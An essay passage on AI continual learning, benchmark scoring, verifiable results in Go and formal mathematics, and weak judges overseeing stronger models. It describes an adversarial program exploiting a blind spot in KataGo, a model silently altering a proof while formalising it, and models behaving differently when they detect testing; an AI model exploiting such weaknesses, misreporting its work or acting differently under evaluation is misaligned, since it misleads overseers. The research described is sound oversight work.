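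They also argue that a model that imitates people inherits their errors. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles when the results contradicted them.

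This second argument is about where a system's knowledge comes from, not when it stops learning. Some game programs, for example, discovered things by trial and error while playing against themselves in training, then stopped learning. Only the argument about streams of experience is an objection to fixing a model's weights after training.

Sutton makes that case more directly in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says that language models can predict what a person would say, but an unexpected event does not change them. Patel objects that a model working on a mathematics problem often abandons a wrong approach and tries another. Sutton repeats that the models do not change in response to what happens to them. He says the hope behind language models is that an agent could be taught everything in advance. He thinks the world is far too big for that, because nobody can anticipate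 which people an agent will work with or what they will be like.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from trying to use the models. He rated them at about five out of ten for simple jobs like tidying up transcripts, but still hired a person, because a person gets better at the job. He compares using the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No pupil could play just from reading the instructions, however good they became. He thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

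### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes memory in a measure of general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The measure covers ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

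| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models.*

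To test memory storage, an examiner gives the system new information and checks in a separate session whether it remembers, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In some proposed tests, the system reads a 3,000-word story or learns a cipher with a made-up name, and has to recall it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user asks the system always to use the Oxford comma, and the examiner checks a week later whether it does so without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues describe language models' failure to retain new information as "amnesia".

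If a product's saved notes count as an external tool, the score of zero was inevitable, because a model with fixed weights and no notes can't access anything from an earlier session. The score therefore confirms how the models work, but it doesn't measure how well a system with some form of lasting memory would do.

The total is more open to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions can count as generally intelligent. With equal weights, such a system would still get 90 out of 100 if it had perfect scores on the other nine abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply the scores together and take a root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50 percent. The ordinary average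 is 43.8 percent, but the geometric mean is 1.9 percent. The calculation evidently replaces the zero with a tiny number, since a true zero would make the mean zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Reynolds's criticism. They warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would be seriously impaired, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

GPT-5 also failed a small test of learning within a session, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback, then abandon it when the examiner changes the rule without warning. Astra's performance in unfamiliar games suggests that newer models are much better at this kind of learning.

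### Does in-context learning count?

One reply to Sutton is that in-context learning counts as learning. Patel's model wrote better paragraphs because of the paragraph he had shown it, whereas Legg and Hutter's program for choosing 0 or 1 improved on a schedule set in advance. Sutton has accepted this. A footnote in his paper with Silver counts both adapting in context and updating weights as ways to learn by trial and error.

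Javed objects that the model learns nothing new when its context changes, because training has already taught it how to respond. But the basic rules of learning in Turing's child machine never change either, and it still learns.

A better objection is that in-context learning may be too limited. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet, replacing a sense they had relied on all their lives. Sutton makes a related point about concepts. A language model forms many of them while its weights are changing, and he wants it to keep forming them. It is an open question whether a network with fixed weights could reorganise itself as thoroughly by reading its context, and the fact that a model can write better paragraphs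 for Patel is not evidence that it could.

### Can notes replace memory?

Another reply is that the model doesn't have to remember anything if something else remembers for it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, makes the point that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. People rely on outside help too, and we don't think a doctor has amnesia because she looks up a patient's history before an appointment.

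Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and database search "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. Putting everything into a long context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated material. Searching a database retrieves facts, but they do not consider it a substitute for a memory that changes with experience. They suggest a module that would continually adjust some of the model's weights.

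Cost and capacity may improve, so Patel's saxophone example shows the more serious difficulty. Notes work well for knowledge that people can put into words, such as a client's preferences or the reason for a design decision, but badly for skills that people cannot describe. H.M. had roughly the opposite problem, since he kept his new skill at mirror drawing but not the memory of practising it. Patel allows that summaries are less fragile in software engineering, where most of the work is already text. A note can also contain a working program, which preserves a skill exactly. A system that manages well with notes as a programmer may therefore still be unable to improve as a film editor.

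### Does a skilled system need to learn?

A system that can already translate Portuguese does not need to learn it, and Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence allows for this. In a reply to Patel, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. He thought the models of 2025 failed at long programming jobs mostly because they were poor at acting over many steps or got confused.

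Patel answered this line of thought in a December 2025 essay, reposted on a forum as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for practice environments where models learn in advance to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

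The argument overlooks the possibility that training models in advance works well enough for most jobs to be worth paying for, even if the models never learn on the job. Excel is much the same in every office, so a company only has to teach a model Excel once. But no company can train a model on what a new client will ask for next month, because nobody knows yet. A system with fixed weights can be extremely useful for work that stays the same, but it would still need its context or notes when the relevant facts are new.

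### Measuring improvement from one task to the next

Experiments can show whether notes and long contexts produce real improvement, but many tests check only recall. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory methods for AI agents, distinguishes storing information from drawing general lessons from past attempts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticises benchmarks that test recall of a fixed history but not whether experience improves later actions. For example, a manager might reject an agent's report because it has no budget. The agent passes a recall test if it can repeat the complaint a week later, but it has learned something useful only if its next report includes a budget.

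*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures later work directly. More than fifty experts contributed to its 120 tasks, which come from 89 professional roles and have five levels each. An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. Another AI agent grades the work against criteria that people wrote. The best system cleared 47.7 percent of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3 percent of the tasks.

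That comes to about 286 levels and 28 finished tasks. The finished tasks account for 140 of the levels, so the system passed an average of about 1.6 levels per task in the other 92 before it failed.

These figures do not show how much the system learned. A system that learned nothing and had a 75 percent chance of passing any level it reached would finish 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 23.7 percent, of the tasks and clear 45.8 percent of the levels, which is almost the same result. If the later levels are harder, though, a system would have to improve to keep its pass rate steady. A fair test of learning would run the same system twice on the same levels, once with its record of the earlier levels and once without. If it passed the fourth level 60 percent of the time with the record and 40 percent without, the benefit of experience would be 20 percentage points.

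The benchmark's makers also suggest using the tasks to train models. This might make the models better at learning from experience, but it would also give them practice at the tasks, so testing whether their learning had improved would require new tasks.

Deployed systems had some forms of continual learning by late 2026. Assistants save memories about their users and put them into later sessions. Sequoia Capital's interview also mentions Tab and Composer, two products from the programming company Cursor, which updates their weights with data from many users. Javed accepts both as examples of continual learning, though inefficient ones. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* concludes that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments", because they repeat the same errors and have trouble with outdated information. Patel had predicted gradual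 progress of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, and expected continual learning to take another five to ten years to reach the human level.

### Thousands of copies and one set of weights

A person has one brain, which changes when they learn something. A language model may run in thousands of sessions at once with the same weights, and what one copy learns about its user stays in that session. Suppose a thousand copies make the same mistake, their customers correct them, and the developer retrains the model overnight on the records. No copy keeps the correction after its session ends, but the next day's model doesn't make the mistake, even though it starts work without having dealt with any customers.

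In Chollet's terms, the corrections were experience for the retraining process and are priors for the new model. The process learned inefficiently, because it needed a thousand corrections where a good employee would need one, but it took one night and every later customer benefits. Greenblatt expects developers to make up for inefficient learning this way, by training a model once on a great deal of data and deploying it many times.

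The process also includes developers, who decide which sessions to use, what counts as an improvement and when to release the new version. Javed asks who would produce new training data if the engineers at the AI companies all went on holiday. If nobody would, the company is the learner, and the model is one of the things it improves. This would change if a model chose its own practice and judged the results well enough to train on them. Another reply to Patel describes a gradual route to continual learning, in which developers retrain a model every week and eventually every day, partly on records of its real work. As the interval gets shorter, it matters less whether we call the result a series of models or a single model that learns.

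Copies of an AI could also pool what they learn. Patel points out that if the copies did every job in the economy and combined their lessons, the AI would in effect be learning all those jobs at once. He thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without better algorithms. Sutton, in Patel's interview, warns that an agent that takes in what a distant copy has learned may take in something that changes or destroys the agent.

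Even harmless lessons can be hard to combine. A copy of the bus model that learns only task A has weights of 5 and 5, and a copy that learns only task B has weights of 8 and 0. Averaging them gives 6.5 and 2.5, which predicts 9 minutes for A instead of 10, and 6.5 for B instead of 8. Training a single model on both copies' examples gives the correct weights of 8 and 2, but somebody has to collect the examples and run the training.

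## Game programs and machine proofs: when the result can be checked

An AI that pooled what thousands of its copies learned might exceed everyone who could examine it. People can still recognise such ability when the result can be checked without relying on their opinion. The rules of Go and chess determine who has won, so a beginner can see that a program has beaten a champion without understanding its moves. In mathematics, a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, even if no mathematician has managed to read the proof.

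### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to enclose territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought such a move gave the opponent too much territory. One commentator on the broadcast called it very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Based on what it had learned from records of human games, AlphaGo estimated that a person would play the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

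Experts soon came to admire move 37, but AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that they were right. The result of a 211-move game shows only that AlphaGo played better than Lee overall. To test the move itself, someone would have to play many games from that position, half with move 37 and half with a more usual move.

AlphaGo had started by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues (2017) describe its training in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. For any position, a neural network gives a probability *p<sub>a</sub>* to each possible move *a*, and a prediction *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then follows some of the likely continuations and produces better probabilities, *π<sub>a</sub>*, because it discovers where the moves lead. The program plays a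 whole game against itself in this way, and the rules supply the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights, *w*, to reduce

(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π<sub>a</sub>* ln *p<sub>a</sub>* + *c*‖*w*‖<sup>2</sup>

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better training data. Nobody has to judge a move at any stage, so the quality of human judgement does not limit how good the program can become.

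After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind then used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

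AlphaGo Zero learned from experience, but it needed far more of it than a person does. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because professionals also learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games. The program's earliest games, between two nearly random players, also contained little worth learning, and Chollet's formula counts relevant information rather than games. Even so, AlphaGo Zero seems to have learned slowly for the number of games it played, although it took little time.

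### Elo ratings

The physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use, and researchers use it for game programs too. If players A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected score of A is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. After the game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is A's actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is a constant, often 20. A player therefore gains little by beating a much weaker opponent and loses a lot by failing to.

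In a tournament with five seconds for each move, the larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The gap is 327 points, so AlphaGo Zero's expected score against Master is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.82</sup>), or about 0.87. AlphaGo Zero scored 0.89 in their 100-game match, which allowed much more time.

The formula uses only the results of games, so it can rank players whom no person can beat. A human champion who lost every game to both programs would learn that both are stronger, but not which is better. Games between the programs can show that, and games against intermediate players connect their ratings to human ones. With a gap of 1,500 points, the weaker player should score about one point in 5,600 games, which is too rare to measure directly. But intermediate players can divide that gap into five steps of 300 points. At each step the weaker player should score about 15 percent,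 which a few hundred games can confirm. Elo ratings also have no maximum, unlike scores on ARC-AGI-3 or a scale based on the share of people who can answer a question.

Adding up the steps makes sense only if strength is a single quantity, so that whoever beats the stronger of two players can also beat the weaker. This is roughly true of people who play each other regularly, but it proved false for Go programs.

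### The blind spot in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any person. This adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from the results. It eventually won more than 97 percent of its games, although it played ordinary Go badly.

In its most effective attack, the adversary builds a small, secure group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses the game because it loses so many stones. A human player of moderate strength would notice the danger.

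By the Elo formula, an adversary that scores 97 percent against KataGo should be rated about 600 points higher. But amateurs easily beat this adversary, and KataGo easily beats amateurs who play normally, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results.

People can also learn the trick. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The program was very skilled, but its weights were fixed, so it could not learn from a loss and he could repeat the attack. A professional who lost a game this way would presumably watch for the attack in the next one.

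Human champions may have blind spots too, which nobody has found because nobody can play millions of training games against a person who never changes. So the experiment doesn't show that people are more reliable than programs in general. But it does limit what we can learn from a rating. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normally, and its rating is no guide to how it will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

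KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others: training the program repeatedly against new adversaries, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the repairs worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which found another version of the ring. The researchers regard Go as a favourable case for making a system robust, because the task is narrow and the programs are extremely strong, so the failure is discouraging for broader systems.

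### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program's victories show that it can do something people can't, but they don't reveal the knowledge behind its play. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of this knowledge from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play it chose with that along lines it rejected, and treated a consistent difference as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that described AlphaZero's games better than human games, and that a weaker, earlier version of the program could learn from examples and then use to choose better moves in related positions.

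Four chess grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after the study than before. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero, not games won, though AlphaZero's record against other programs is a good reason to think its moves are usually better.

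If the finding holds, people can learn at least some superhuman skill once somebody has found a way to present it. A player who has learned the idea behind a strange move can also judge where it applies, without relying only on the final result.

### Errors in FrontierMath

The rules of a game determine who won, but somebody has to write the answer key for a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of original problems. Most would take a specialist several hours, and some would take several days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer matches the key. If the key is right, an examiner can score the model without being able to solve the problem.

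Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, a review using AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
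|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

*Changes to FrontierMath in June 2026; the original totals follow from the other columns.*

Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, and 19 of its 50 had errors. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 62 percent. Some of the errors may not have changed the answer, but the old scores may still have understated what the best models could do. The people who wrote the problems were working near the limit of their ability, where mistakes are hard for them or their colleagues to notice.

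In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two of the 43 problems are public and Epoch AI normally scores only the private ones, so the figure probably means 40 out of 41. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so the score is weaker evidence for an OpenAI model than it would be for another company's. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was valid, although Epoch AI's reviewers try to exclude problems that a model could solve by a shortcut.

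### What a proof checker guarantees

Research mathematicians usually want to know whether a statement is true and why, so they need a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if the proof establishes the stated theorem from the axioms, the assumptions that Lean starts with. The kernel applies the same check whether the proof came from a student or from a machine whose reasoning no one can follow.

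Lean can accept a proof that rests on an unproved assumption if its author adds an extra axiom or uses "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a command that detects this by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends. If the list contains only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library, the proof has no hidden assumption of this kind.

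The remaining risk is that the formal theorem may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. An impossible condition like this can go unnoticed in a long formal theorem, or the theorem can be much weaker than the paper's claim. To find such cases, the researchers had one language model translate the formal statements back into literal English, with instructions not to repair anything odd, and had another compare the result with the original claim. This helps, but the comparison is again a matter of judgement that the kernel doesn't check.

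Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Lean versions of those solutions would have passed its check, but the claim of a breakthrough would still have been false.

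### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof by an internal model that the solutions can break down, along with a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

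A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) pointed out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written proof and the Lean proof differ. As a simple example of how this can happen, they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which gives −1 at *x* = 0, while the correct value is 1. When they asked for the proof in Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

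In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma (a minor result that helps to prove the main one) limits how rapidly a certain function and its derivatives can vary. To control the first *m* derivatives of this function, the written version needs bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Lean accepts the complete proof, so the weaker lemma must be enough for that proof, but this doesn't confirm the stronger lemma in the paper. The paper and the Lean version also differ on a later bound on pressure, in both the formula and the argument for it.

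Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, and that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

Provided the final statement is right, the Lean version is strong evidence that a machine can prove a theorem that defeated the best mathematicians, even if the written proof doesn't match the Lean version. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the methods, because the written proof is the only version they can reasonably study, and Lean has not checked it.

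Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. That result concerns all possible texts, and people may still be able to check a particular one. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi's more hopeful observation that, in another set of AI results, the statements a person had to read were a small fraction of the proof the kernel had checked. An expert who could never follow a thousand-page proof may well be able to check a one-page theorem and its definitions.

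### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all written by the same unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

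OpenAI published results on about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. This isn't quite a success rate, because the company left out results it considered too minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without the failures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem the model is good at, though they would not affect whether any proof is correct.

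About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean versions. OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that the results without Lean versions could contain errors. Its earlier release of ten results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had included formal proofs, and the company had taken responsibility for their correctness.

A manuscript may come with Lean files but no formal proof of its main result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 groups of related manuscripts. Its initial labels mark 19 groups as having a Lean version of the main result, and another 5 as having Lean versions only of companion results. In one group, four of the nine manuscripts have Lean files, and these cover only technical lemmas. The labels record which files exist, but don't show that anyone ran them through Lean or checked everything they depend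 on.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the release, but that figure is a poor guide to how many errors there are, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day.

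### What mathematicians had established by December 2026

The most clearly confirmed result is an earlier one, on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. An OpenAI model found arrangements that do better by a factor that grows as a fixed power of *n*. OpenAI reports that a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and plby's *Erdos90* contains a Lean version, which provides a formal check. Most of the October manuscripts don't seem to have a comparable set of checks.

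*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, and OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Confirming a reported mistake is much easier than finding it, so these experts could help even if they couldn't have written the proofs.

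The same work shows that an AI reviewer finding no fault is weak evidence that a proof is correct. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture in algebra, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. By contrast, a proof that the Lean kernel accepts is wrong only if the statement, the axioms or the kernel itself is at fault.

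By late November, mathematicians had reached no public verdict on most of the 722 manuscripts. Sutherland expected most to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean versions, which were the majority. Infobae also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. His reaction is fair criticism of the writing, but it isn't evidence that the theorem is false.

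OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. Two were a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. OpenAI published the model's output for both. It also said the model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe elementary particles. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript, saying they wanted to be convinced it was correct, but released it about a month later after complaints.

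Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, wrote that the committee had mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. He objected to OpenAI's claim that one part of the manuscript completed the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. He also denied that the work solves half of the prize problem. Woit is a harsh critic, and others may judge the work more kindly. Lean can't settle this dispute, because the formal theorem may be correct and still not be about the physical theory that OpenAI named.

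Publicity can also understate a result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays a New Scientist report of December 4 about an OpenAI proof on Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations that computer scientists use to study how hard a computation is. After OpenAI published the proof, it took outside researchers who knew the field, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, to notice that it also solved a harder problem than the one the model had been working on.

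## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

Somebody has to read a treatment plan or a legal opinion to judge whether it is sound, because no game result or proof checker can settle the question. If the system that wrote it is more capable than anyone available to read it, the reader is a weaker judge, meaning someone who assesses an answer they could not have produced. Patients and jurors have always been in this position with human experts, and philosophers wrote about the problem long before AI researchers ran experiments on it.

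### Goldman's novice and two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a related problem, in which two experts disagree and a novice has to choose between them without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
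- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to rate them, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interests or biases that could distort what the experts say
- the experts' track records

A novice can't check most of the technical claims in an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. This warning applies even more to language models, which reply fluently on any subject whether or not they are right. An unanswered objection is still informative, provided someone capable enough is there to raise it.

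Agreement is worth less than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his own word, even if he is usually right. Let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and the second expert believing a claim *H*. By the rules of probability, learning that both believe it multiplies the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

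If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, the second fraction is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose two AI models each endorse 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and a novice initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80 percent. If the models err independently, a second endorsement raises it to 94 percent. But suppose they share most of their errors, so that after the first endorses a claim, the second agrees 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 80 percent of the time if it is false. The second endorsement then raises the probability to only 83 percent. If models that learned from much of the same text share errors like this, agreement among ten of them may be little stronger evidence than one endorsement.

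Shared errors also weaken appraisals if the appraisers are AI models too. Human appraisers may make different mistakes, but on the hardest questions they are weaker judges themselves. Evidence of bias is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A company that sells an AI model has an interest in what the model tells customers, and training on human approval can teach a model to please people. This is a reason for caution about all such models, but it doesn't help a novice choose between two that were trained in the same way.

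Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea how it works. Track records are easier to collect for machines than for people, because an examiner can put thousands of questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, while a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. But the record covers only questions that somebody can eventually check, and it may not extend to a different kind of question. KataGo had an excellent record but lost when someone played against it in an unfamiliar way. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently outside the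 test.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem, but it accepts Goldman's reason for assessing the experts rather than the issue itself, which is that the experts' training gives them too great an advantage over the novice. AI researchers have run more ambitious experiments, in which they try to give a novice enough help to judge the issue.

### Sandwiching

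Researchers call this work scalable oversight. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it aims to design procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. An experimenter who can't find out the right answers can't tell whether a procedure worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem, which she called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts check how well they did only at the end.

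*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version tried at the AI company Anthropic. Participants chatted with a model and then answered multiple-choice questions, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each set and answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

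| | Examination questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, by the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
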